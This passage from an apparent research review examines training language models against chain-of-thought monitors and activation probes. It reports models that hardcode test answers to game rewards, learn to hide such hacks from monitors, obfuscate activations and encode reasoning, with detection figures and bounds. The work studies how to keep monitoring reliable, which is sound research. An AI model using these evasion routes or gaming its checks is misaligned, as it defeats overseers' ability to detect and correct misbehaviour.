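In the example where the rate of unflagged misbehaviour starts at 0.005, selecting for it would take 139 samples per response to raise the rate to 0.5. The KL divergence would then be only 1.97 nats, so even a small divergence can take many samples to reach.

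### Why the bound gives no number of steps

The bound compares the model before and after training, regardless of how many steps training took. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, a run that reaches 1 nat at step 100 would reach 2.65 nats at about step 163. A run that reaches 1 nat at step 1,000 would reach 2.65 nats at about step 1,630. The learning rate, batch size and reward all affect how fast the model diverges. Even a divergence of 2.65 nats may not change the flag rate.

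The number of training steps also depends on how soon the model first samples an evasive response. If unflagged misbehaviour starts at 1 in 10,000 responses instead of 1 in 200, the minimum KL divergence needed to raise it to half of responses roughly doubles, from 1.96 to 3.91 nats, but the expected number of rollouts before the first example rises fiftyfold. At the 256 rollouts per step that Wong and colleagues used, the first example would take about 39 steps on average instead of less than one.

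This may explain why some runs never produce subtle hacks. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which the hacks were often lazy and obvious. Hidden hacks, for which a probe would have been most useful, almost never appeared during training, so training didn't reinforce them. Longer runs are more likely to produce them. If 1 in 10,000 rollouts contained a hidden hack, a run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step would produce about ten, and each one that training reinforced would make further hidden hacks more likely.

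### Why a proxy first helps and then misleads

The idea that a monitor may improve a model for a while and then mislead its developer comes from research on reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment, and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Then they optimised a language model against one of these proxies and watched the gold reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the following curves fitted their results:

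$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the gain erodes. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward rises by 1 at a divergence of 4 nats, but the gain falls to 0.75 at 9 nats, although the proxy's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

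For a monitor, the proxy is the absence of a flag and the true reward is the absence of misbehaviour. Part of the gap between them can arise without clever evasion. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that raises the score. With normal distributions and a variance of 3 for the true reward and 1 for the noise, the true reward rises on average by three quarters of any gain in the proxy. Under these assumptions, the true reward would never fall. A decline would require another cause, such as a type of response that the proxy consistently misjudges and that becomes common only under training. An example would be a style of hacking that is new to the monitor.

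A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Later work has confirmed the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data do not show that the logarithmic form is better.

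Aouad and colleagues added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2rM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $r$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ comes from the same inequality as the bound on flag rates, applied to a normally distributed reward instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The part with $M$ limits how much movement the data can support. With $r = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, divergence beyond about 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit on true reward any further. Doubling that figure would take about 6,000 times as many comparisons.

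The predicted dependence on data closely fitted the experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a method that reweights the starting model's responses, so they don't test the reinforcement learning curve. If monitors behave similarly, extra labeled examples improve robustness only slowly. But these studies measured reward rather than detection, so a developer can't use their constants to predict the point at which a monitor's detection rate will have halved.

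### Activation monitors and changes that leave no trace in the text

In a simple example, a model's activation consists of two numbers and a probe reads only the first. Misbehaving responses produce the activation (2, 1) and harmless ones produce (−2, 1), so the probe scores them 2 and −2. If every activation is rotated by a quarter turn and the next layer's weights are changed to undo the rotation, the activations become (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The model's output stays the same, so its KL divergence from the original model is zero, but the probe now scores both kinds of response at −1. A probe refitted to read the second number separates them as well as before.

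Real language models allow the same change. *SliceGPT* and *QuaRot*, two methods for making models cheaper to run, both depend on it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation for one block of a transformer, the standard design of a language model. The block computes $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is now any nonlinear function. For a rotation $Q$, replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$:

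$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx) = QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x) = Q\,F(x)$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear step and returns afterwards, so every block passes on a rotated version of the same information, and the last layer can undo the rotation. Between blocks, many models apply RMSNorm, which rescales an activation vector by its length. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that the rotation passes through this step unchanged, and *QuaRot* (2024) relies on the same theorem. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a model that uses it has to be rewritten in an equivalent form before the rotation can be applied.

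*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checked the argument numerically on a small network. A rotation moved the activations far without changing the network's function, and an alignment fitted afterwards recovered the original coordinates almost perfectly.

So a frozen probe can fail at zero output divergence. That doesn't mean that training will make it fail, or that a refitted probe will always recover:

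- In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful responses because their activations had drifted across its boundary. The harmful and harmless groups remained separable.
- *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) restored drifted probes in all nine cases with a linear map and a shift. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the drift. Under a different training objective, the information itself disappeared and newly trained probes lost accuracy too.
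- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a case where probes kept working, after a model had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

The refitted probe should be simple, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can succeed through its own capacity, regardless of what the model represents (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, 2026).

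Running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model restores the KL bound, because the score then depends only on the text. But this requires an extra pass through the copy, and the probe no longer reads what the trained model is computing.

### Two ways to lower a probe's score

When the probe reads the trained model itself, training can lower the score by changing what the model writes or by changing the activations behind the same words. Let $m_\theta(y)$ be the score for response $y$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$. The expected score is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)\,m_\theta(y)$ over all responses. Since $\theta$ appears in both factors, the product rule gives

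$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[m] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[m_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{text term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, m_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{activation term}}$$

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set out this formula for random processes in general.

A toy example with two adjustable numbers shows the difference. The number $a$ sets the probability of a hack, $\sigma(a)$, and $b$ sets the probe's score on the hack, $\sigma(b)$, where $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Honest responses score 0. If the model hacks half the time and the probe gives each hack 0.8, the expected score is 0.4. Its gradient is 0.20 with respect to $a$ and 0.08 with respect to $b$. Gradient descent using the full gradient makes the model hack less often and also makes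 each hack look more harmless to the probe.

If the developer uses the score only as a reward, the training program treats 0.8 as a fixed number, so the activation term drops out and only $a$ changes. Schulman and colleagues note that the text term needs only sampled values of the function, not its derivatives, which is why reinforcement learning can use a reward from any source. A chain-of-thought monitor has no activation term, because the weights affect its score only through the words the model samples. A probe used only as a reward is therefore in much the same position as a chain-of-thought monitor.

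### Does this protect the probe?

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong post, argues that training against tools that read a model's internals, nicknamed "the most forbidden technique", can help. It summarises a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, put no direct pressure on activations to fool a probe. Any evasion has to come through changes in the text, such as presenting hardcoding as a sensible engineering decision, and a reader can often spot these. The post adds that the proof doesn't make careless training against probes safe, since models have learned to fool chain-of-thought monitors even when no gradient passed through the monitors.

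The main objection is that real networks do not have separate numbers for text and activations. An update $\Delta\theta$ that changes what the model writes also changes the score of a response whose wording stays the same, by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla_\theta\, m_\theta(y)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The change can raise or lower the probe's score. Without the activation term, no gradient directly targets a lower score, but training can still favor a decrease once it has happened. Suppose a model can write the same hack in two styles, and the probe scores both at 0.9. Ordinary drift in the activations then lowers one style's score to 0.4. That style now loses less reward, so training makes it more common. The probe would still score it at 0.9 on the starting model's activations, so the model now evades the probe through changed activations, even though no gradient passed through the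 probe. The proof is correct about each update, but obfuscated activations can still build up over many updates.

The post accepts much of this. It says that a probe penalty favours any strategy that produces activations scoring below the probe's threshold, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning no part of the reward depends on activations. It suggests that the risk may be greatest where honest ways of earning reward are hard to find. In one adversarial study it cites, about 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and the trained model.

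People also disagree about which way of training against a probe does more lasting damage to detection. In the discussion under *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), one commenter guesses that reinforcement learning would be worse, because evasion learned through text would carry over to other probes, while a gradient through one probe would mostly break only that probe. The post's author is less concerned about training on a probe without passing gradients through it, but says the probe could still break. The author worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, which may teach the model to form representations that no probe can read. If the probe stays frozen during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterward. Another commenter replies that a model that has so far shifted its representations only linearly will probably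 continue to do so, in which case refitting would keep working.

The two-term formula settles only a small part of this dispute. Using the score as a reward removes the direct push on activations, which should slow their obfuscation. The size of the slowdown depends on how often drift lowers a hack's score and how quickly training reinforces the result, and the formula gives neither rate.

It also leaves out selection between finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that rejecting models with a detector differs from training against it, because rejection only chooses among models that training would have produced anyway. Rejection can still offer little protection. If 1% of candidate models are aligned and those are twice as likely to pass as the rest, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. By the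 best-of-$n$ formula, applied to whole models instead of responses, keeping the lowest-scoring of ten runs moves the distribution over finished models by at most 1.40 nats. But because this choice compares complete sets of weights, it can favour a run whose activations changed by chance in a way the probe misses, even if the probe's score was never part of the reward.

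## Experiments that put a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward

In early 2025, Baker and colleagues published an experiment in which they penalised a model whenever a chain-of-thought monitor raised an alarm. Later papers, including *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), summarise it as showing that this penalty can suppress the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than the behaviour itself. Researchers have since tried to work out which rewards have this effect and whether an additional reward can prevent it.

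### When the two parts of the reward conflict

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) split the reward into a part that depends on the model's output and a part that depends on its reasoning. They classify each pair of parts before training starts. Monitorability should improve if the two parts are aligned, stay about the same if they are orthogonal, and fall if they are in conflict.

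Suppose a coding model earns its output reward by passing a visible test, and hardcoding is the easiest way to pass. A penalty for reasoning that mentions hardcoding conflicts with the output reward, because the model earns the most by hardcoding without writing about it. A small bonus for reasoning in English is roughly orthogonal to the output reward, since the model can plan either kind of program in English. A bonus for announcing which kind of program it will write is aligned with the output reward, provided the developer checks the announcement against the program.

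Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. Whether they conflict may depend on the model as well as on the rewards. A penalty on mentions of hardcoding doesn't reduce the reward of a model that can solve every problem honestly, so the same two rewards could conflict for a weak model but not for a strong one.

A monitor's performance can fall even when the model conceals nothing. If the monitor has to infer, from the model's reasoning, a hidden fact on which the correct answer depends, then a model that gets worse at the task will work out this fact less often, and the monitor will predict it less well. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) measures monitorability by a prediction of this kind and controls for the model's accuracy. With that control, length penalties and KL regularization had no consistent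 effect. Adversarial training, which penalised the model when the monitor was right, reduced the monitor's performance. Rewarding the model for being easy to monitor did not reliably improve it, so claims that a suitable reward can preserve monitorability need close examination.

### Monitorability as mutual information

The most detailed claim of this kind comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as hardcoding. An ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning will be more accurate than an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt, by some amount $\delta$. They prove that

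$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

Reading the reasoning can't help a monitor detect hardcoding if the reasoning carries no information about it beyond what the prompt gives. High accuracy takes disproportionately more information. For a yes-or-no property where both answers are equally likely given the prompt, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the reasoning to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

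A developer usually can't reward information about $Y$ directly, because that would take labels showing which responses are hacks. Anwar and colleagues reward information about the output instead, which needs no labels. The two quantities are related by

$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The last term is information about the output that doesn't help predict the property any further. For example, reasoning that settles only which variable names a program will use is informative about the output, but it doesn't help a monitor detect hardcoding. Fu and colleagues object to the objective for this reason. The reply is a proof that if training only ever adds information to the reasoning, an ideal monitor can't get worse at predicting any property of the output, and must get better at predicting at least one. But that property may not be the one that matters to the developer, and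 training may delete some information while adding other information.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons, and the theory bounds the loss from each. A monitor may wrongly predict which output will follow from the reasoning (the information gap) or wrongly judge whether that output has the property (elicitation error). A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap.

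### A reward for reasoning that predicts the output

The objective compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is after the other reasoning traces sampled for the same prompt. For rollout $i$ in a group of 16,

$$\hat I_i = \ln \pi(o_i\mid z_i,x) - \ln\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average across the group, the estimate is $\ln 8$, about 2.1 nats. The estimate cannot exceed $\ln 16$, about 2.8 nats, because the average includes the rollout's own reasoning. In a maths environment that accepts any negative number as correct, a model might write out a sincere attempt and then answer −50. It would give that answer about the same probability whatever it had written, so the estimate would be near zero.

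But the estimate is also near zero when all 16 rollouts reason soundly to the same correct answer, because that answer is equally likely after any of the traces. The objective therefore gives little reward on problems that a model always solves.

Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant $a$ and cap the result at $b$. They tested it on three tasks:

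- In the Python task, the model sees two unit tests and can hardcode their answers. A third test, which it never sees, identifies the hacks.
- In the maths task, the environment accepts negative answers to hard problems, and the system prompt hints at this.
- In the Lean task, the model translates a theorem into the formal language Lean 4. Any statement that compiles earns the reward, even a meaningless one, and another language model judges whether the translation is faithful.

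The models and the monitor all came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning on the Python task, the researchers fine-tuned the model on hardcoded programs to make sure it would try both hardcoded and non-hardcoded ones.

In the Python task, a program that passes the visible tests earns 1. The monitor adds 1 if the reasoning looks honest and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A hack that the monitor catches therefore earns 0, less than the 1 earned by an honest failure that it accepts. An honest pass and an undetected hack both earn 2, so the reward doesn't favour honesty over evasion once the model can do both.

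### What happened to detection

The runs lasted 1,500 steps on the Python task, 2,000 on the maths task and 1,000 on the Lean task. The Lean settings list a generation batch size of 64 and four updates per batch. If the batch size is measured in rollouts, 1,000 optimizer steps used at most 16,000 rollouts.

The results below are averages over the last 100 steps, from three seeds on the first two tasks and two on the Lean task. Anwar and colleagues report the monitor's accuracy but not its detection rate. Accuracy and the hacking rate together still give upper and lower bounds on the share of all responses that are undetected hacks. That share is at most the smaller of the hacking rate and the monitor's error rate, and at least the hacking rate minus the accuracy, because every caught hack counts as a correct verdict.

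| Task | Reward | Hacking | Monitor accuracy | Undetected hacks, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 96% | 92% | 3–8% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 44–72% |
| Python | Task, monitor and information | 12% | 89% | 0–11% |
| Maths | Task only | 99% | 32% | 67–68% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 90–94% |
| Maths | Task, monitor and information | 1% | 94% | 0–1% |
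| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% | 69–84% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and information | 26% | 51% | 0–26% |

Adding the monitor to the reward on the Python task cut hacking from 96% to 72% of responses, but undetected hacks rose from at most 8% of responses to at least 44%, which left the developer considerably worse off. By the same arithmetic, the share of hacks that the monitor caught fell from at least 92% to at most 40% on the Python task, and from about 31% to between 3% and 7% on the maths task.

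The Lean task gives less clear evidence about monitor pressure. By the end of training, the monitor caught at most 19% of hacks when it was not in the reward and at most 1% when it was. Most of the drop in detection therefore also occurred in the control run and can't be attributed to the penalty.

The maths and Lean tasks were also much harder to solve honestly than the Python task. Models trained on the true reward, which can't be hacked in these ways, passed 78% of the time on Python, 24% on maths and 34% on Lean. When the monitor was part of the reward, the hacking rate ended at 72% on Python, 97% on maths and 98% on Lean. This fits the idea that the rewards conflict more when a model has no honest way to earn them, but three tasks, each with its own prompts, are too few to establish it.

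#### The course of training

The text gives a step number for only one turning point. On the Python task, the model hacked less for roughly the first 400 steps under the monitor reward, then returned to hacking with reasoning that the monitor accepted. A developer who stopped at step 400 might have concluded that the penalty worked. If the 400 steps were optimizer steps with the Lean task's batch settings, they amounted to about 6,400 rollouts.

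The rest of each run appears only as smoothed curves, so a half-point for detection can't be calculated from the published numbers. A repeat of the Lean experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model has published values for the first and last 20 batches. Under the monitor reward, accuracy fell from 68% to 2% while hacking rose from 6% to 98%. Undetected hacks therefore rose from at most 6% of responses to at least 95%. With the information reward added, accuracy fell from 65% to 51% and hacking rose from 5% to 18%.

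The Gemma figures also imply that this monitor's false-positive rate was far above 1%. At the start, 6% of responses were hacks and the monitor's accuracy was 68%, so it must have wrongly flagged between 28% and 34% of the harmless responses.

The outcome changed for some seeds when Anwar and colleagues used a different monitor, a Llama model, on the maths task, with instructions that described the loophole. Two of three runs stayed largely honest under monitor pressure. The third run, which had the same reward and nominal budget but a different seed, learned to evade the monitor and hacked on nearly all problems.

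### Testing the assumptions

The information reward clearly reduced hacking in these experiments. The stronger claim that it kept the reasoning monitorable depends on monitor accuracy, which is a poor guide when hacks are very rare or very common. In the runs with the information reward, a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 88% on the Python task, 99% on the maths task and 74% on the Lean task. The actual monitor scored 89%, 94% and 51%, which is worse on the maths and Lean tasks. A developer can't tell from its accuracy on those two tasks whether it would catch the hacks that remain.

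In the Python run with only the task reward, by contrast, the monitor was 92% accurate even though the estimated information was almost zero. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 96%.

Anwar and colleagues also argue that information and accuracy fall together under monitor pressure. The rank correlation between the two over the course of training was strong on the Python and maths tasks (0.93 and 0.87), but −0.1 on the Lean task. They write that the information estimate deteriorated further with the monitor in the reward than without it on all three tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the final values, which were slightly higher with the monitor on the Python task (0.004 against 0.002) and the Lean task (0.023 against 0.019).

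The mutual information estimate is rough. Mutual information can't be negative, but on the maths task the average estimate ended at −0.16 under monitor pressure. Dividing by output length and sampling at a temperature above 1 may both contribute. Negative values matter for training because the reward has an upper cap but no lower one. At the maths settings ($a = 3$, $b = 0.1$), a response can gain at most 0.1, while responses from the monitor-only run would have lost at least 0.48 on average. On this task, the objective may therefore mainly penalise answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

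Choosing the two constants takes some care. For a 3-billion-parameter model on the Python task, a low cap failed to prevent hacking and a high cap led to degenerate programs. A distilled DeepSeek model needed a much larger multiplier than the Qwen models. A developer who uses the hacking rate to pick these settings is using labels, even though the reward itself needs none.

#### Readable reasoning and informative reasoning

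Anwar and colleagues had another language model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning how easily a person could follow it. Legibility was at least 3.9 for every reward on every task, even in the runs where the monitor missed almost every hack, so reasoning can stay readable without revealing the misbehaviour.

Coverage rose with the information reward, from 1.7 to 2.6 on the Python task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task. On the maths task, it rose from 2.1 with the task reward alone to 3.3 when the monitor was added, and stayed at 3.3 with the information reward. Of the two maths models that scored 3.3, one hacked on 97% of problems and the other on 1%, so the score can't be used to distinguish thorough reasoning from an attempt that looks thorough but is ignored in the answer.

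Anwar and colleagues give an example of such an attempt in an earlier version of the paper. They asked a model how much of a melting snowball remains. Without the information reward, the model reasoned to one half but answered −50, and the monitor judged the response to be genuine. With the reward, it reasoned to one half and answered one half. Both answers were wrong, since the correct answer is one fifth, but the second followed from the reasoning. In the same version, they also claimed that the objective could restore degraded monitorability when applied as a separate stage of training. The abstract of the October 2026 version omits this claim.

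#### Copying the answer into the reasoning

The simplest way to make an output predictable is to write it out in the reasoning first. On the Lean task, 53% of reasoning traces contained the complete output after training with the information reward, compared with none after training on the true reward. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as drafting, because the copied text usually begins a little past the middle of the reasoning and the model sometimes corrects it afterwards. When they deleted the copied passages and reran the monitor, its accuracy barely changed on any task. On the Lean task it went from 51.2% to 51.6%, but this is weak evidence that the monitor doesn't depend on the copied text, because it made so little use of the reasoning there that deleting part of it would not be expected to lower its accuracy.

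They also trained gpt-oss-120b for 500 steps on difficult science questions and told it that the reward favored predictable answers. The model stated its answer at least twice in 55% of traces, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses. The information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, which they do not consider a meaningful difference, though it is an increase of a quarter. Under the ordinary prompt, task accuracy was 82% with the information reward and 91% with the task reward alone.

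#### Reasoning that only the model can read

The most serious gap in the objective is that its probabilities come from the model being trained. The model is therefore rewarded for reasoning that helps it predict the output, even if no one else can interpret that reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models penalised for particular wording in their reasoning can learn to encode the same reasoning in other terms.

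Anwar and colleagues looked for this failure in an arithmetic task with two directly opposed rewards, one for the correct answer and one for reasoning that led the monitor to predict a wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter model solved nearly all the equations when trained without the second reward. When trained with both, it still solved about 60%, and the monitor rejected almost every trace.

They then added the information reward in five runs. One model stopped misleading the monitor and solved nearly everything with longer, clearer reasoning. Three partly misled it. The fifth failed at the task and produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode, but its run had by far the highest information estimate. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the monitor wrongly rejected 80% of traces even with the information reward. When they warned the monitor that steps might be missing, the reward restored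 nearly all of the monitor's accuracy.

The theory accounts for the fifth run, in which information about the output and the monitor's information gap were both high. Scoring the reasoning with a different model would remove the reward for a private code, but Anwar and colleagues expect this to create new estimation problems and leave it to later work. For now, encoded reasoning seems hard for models to learn without losing ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that training failed to make current models reason subtly about malicious tasks when a monitor read both the reasoning and the outputs.

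### Paying for disclosure

A developer can also reward the model when the monitor finds something. Fu and colleagues gave models prompts with an added influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. A response gets a reward of 4 if the answer follows the influence and the reasoning openly attributes the choice to it. It gets −2 if only one of the two shows the influence, and 0 if neither does. The two parts of this reward look aligned in Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, because the model gains nothing by hiding the influence.

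They measured the results with a refinement of Guan and colleagues' adjusted rate, which divides the monitor's true positive rate by $R$, the smallest share of the behaviour that the influence must have caused. Fu and colleagues prove that the result is only an upper limit. The detection rate $r_c$ for behaviour that the influence really caused satisfies

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\text{TPR}+R-1}{R}\Big\} \;\le\; r_c \;\le\; \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\text{TPR}}{R}\Big\}$$

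With $R$ at 0.75 and a monitor that flags 30% of the misbehaviour, the adjusted rate is 40%. But if most of the flags fell on responses in which the model would have misbehaved anyway, the monitor may have caught as little as 7% of the misbehaviour that the influence caused. The two limits are equal only if the model never misbehaves without the influence, or if the monitor flags all or none of the misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026.

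Fu and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 24 billion parameters for one pass through the data, then scored them with three monitors not used in training. Each monitor gave a model an upper and a lower score, calculated by multiplying an upper and a lower limit by the true negative rate. Both scores rose for every combination of model and monitor, but the size of the increase varied widely. With one monitor, the upper score for Mistral Small, the largest model, rose from 46 to 76 and the lower score from 37 to 62. With the same monitor, the upper score for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by less than one point. Each model was trained with only one seed. Scores are available only from before and after training, so they can't be used to plot detection against training effort.

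The two limits can also move in opposite directions, which leaves it unclear whether training helped. After a model was trained on its own responses with a different method that used no monitor reward, the upper limit on one task rose by 12 points while the lower limit fell by 6.

The reward can favour deception when the influence pushes towards it. If the model discloses the influence in a share $d$ of its deceptive responses, those responses earn $4d - 2(1-d) = 6d - 2$ on average. An honest response that ignores the influence earns 0, so deceiving earns more whenever $d$ exceeds one third. Training can therefore make a model more open about deception but also more willing to deceive, and neither score measures how often it deceives.

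In one test, the models had to market an app that collects user data and were told that it would get fewer downloads unless they advertised privacy. The original Qwen model wrote that it rejected deception but then advertised privacy, and the three monitors flagged one of twelve readings of its reasoning. The trained model also advertised privacy, but it mentioned the pressure for downloads in its reasoning, and the monitors flagged all twelve readings. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the model stays this open when instructed to conceal the influence or avoid a monitor.

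## Experiments that put an activation monitor in the training signal

A falling score from a probe is harder to interpret than one from a chain-of-thought monitor, because a model can lower the probe's score without changing its text. The score can also be low because the probe never worked during training, as in Zhou and Tao's experiment.

### A large nominal budget and almost no effective one

Zhou and Tao trained against each of three monitors with three seeds and a nominal budget of 120 steps. With eight rollouts per problem and a batch size of 16, 120 steps come to 15,360 rollouts if the batch size counts problems and 1,920 if it counts rollouts. To enter the reward, a monitor had to pass an offline test on 256 programs, half of them hacks, from the later steps of an unmonitored run. Passing required an AUROC of at least 0.65 and a confidence interval entirely above 0.5. An activation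 probe and two scores for early commitment to an answer passed. A language-model judge failed and was left out of the reward, so the experiment can't show whether a weak monitor might still have changed the course of training.

| Monitor in the reward | Offline AUROC | Step at which near-pure hacking began | Final share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | – | 54 | 98% |
| Activation probe | 0.775 | 28, 58, 49 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
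| Commitment score, five cuts | 0.751 | not reached, 40, 96 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Commitment score, one cut | 0.732 | 54, not reached, not reached | 93%, 13%, 9% |

A run counts as near-pure hacking from the first of five consecutive steps in which fewer than 10% of programs pass the held-out tests. In all six runs that penalised the commitment score, the median score was zero at the end, so models could lower the score without giving up the exploit.

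The probe had the best offline result but the worst outcomes. This is weak evidence about probes in general, because the training software read the probe at the wrong token. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the last token of the program. During training, their software appended a fixed exchange in which the model affirms that it answered truthfully, then read the probe at the end of that exchange, where its score stayed around $10^{-9}$.

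The probe was supposed to influence training in two ways, through a penalty in the reward and through a gradient passed back into the activations. A score of $10^{-9}$ disables both, since the penalty is negligible and the gradient is proportional to the slope of the probe's output function,

$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

which is also about $10^{-9}$ at that score. At a score of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so the gradient was roughly 250 million times weaker than it would have been in the middle of the probe's range. The effective budget was therefore close to zero by either route.

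*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses probes to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, also warns that a probe can classify held-out examples well and still give nearly the same score to everything the current model produces. A developer can quickly check for this by scoring the first batch of rollouts with the same code that the training run will use and looking at the spread of the scores.

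Three seeds per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur under one configuration, but not how often. If all three runs turn to hacking, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends down to 29%. If one of the three does, the interval runs from 1% to 91%. The runs that had not turned to hacking by step 120 might have done so later, since another run did so only at step 96. There was only one unmonitored run, and every monitored run used the same probe.

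Zhou and Tao also chose a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001. They adapted their environment from an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues. They note that in that study, hacking and probe evasion were common at this coefficient, while honest models appeared when both the KL penalty and the detector penalty were higher.

### A probe penalty on sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had an early success in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means that a model praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. They trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's activations, and subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They chose the multiple so that the penalty's spread was three quarters of the original reward's. A chat model then wrote up to 32 responses to each request, and they kept the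 one with the highest penalised reward.

To measure sycophancy without the probe, the researchers had GPT-4 compare feedback on 300 poems. GPT-4 judged how often the model's feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem, and how often it became more positive when the user disliked it. The gap between the two rates is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for a completely sycophantic one. As the number of responses to select from grew, the gap widened under the original reward but narrowed under the penalised one.

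This was a mild test of evasion. The experiment used no optimizer steps on the chat model and at most 32 samples per request, which by the best-of-$n$ formula gives a divergence of no more than 2.5 nats. The probe read the reward model, which also stayed fixed, so the only way to lower the probe's score was to select different text. The experiment shows that a probe penalty can improve behaviour under light selection, but not what would happen over hundreds of updates.

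### When lie detectors produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, applied much more pressure. They built a dataset of about 65,000 answer pairs, each with one truthful answer and one contradicted by information in the prompt. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

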